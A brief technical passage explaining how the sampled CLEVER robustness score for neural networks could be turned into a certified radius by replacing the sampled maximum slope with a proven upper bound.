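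To turn the CLEVER score into a certificate, a verifier would have to replace the sampled estimate of the maximum slope with a proven upper bound over the whole ball. The resulting radius may be much smaller than the score, but apart from rounding errors, no starting point could lead an attack to a counterexample inside it.
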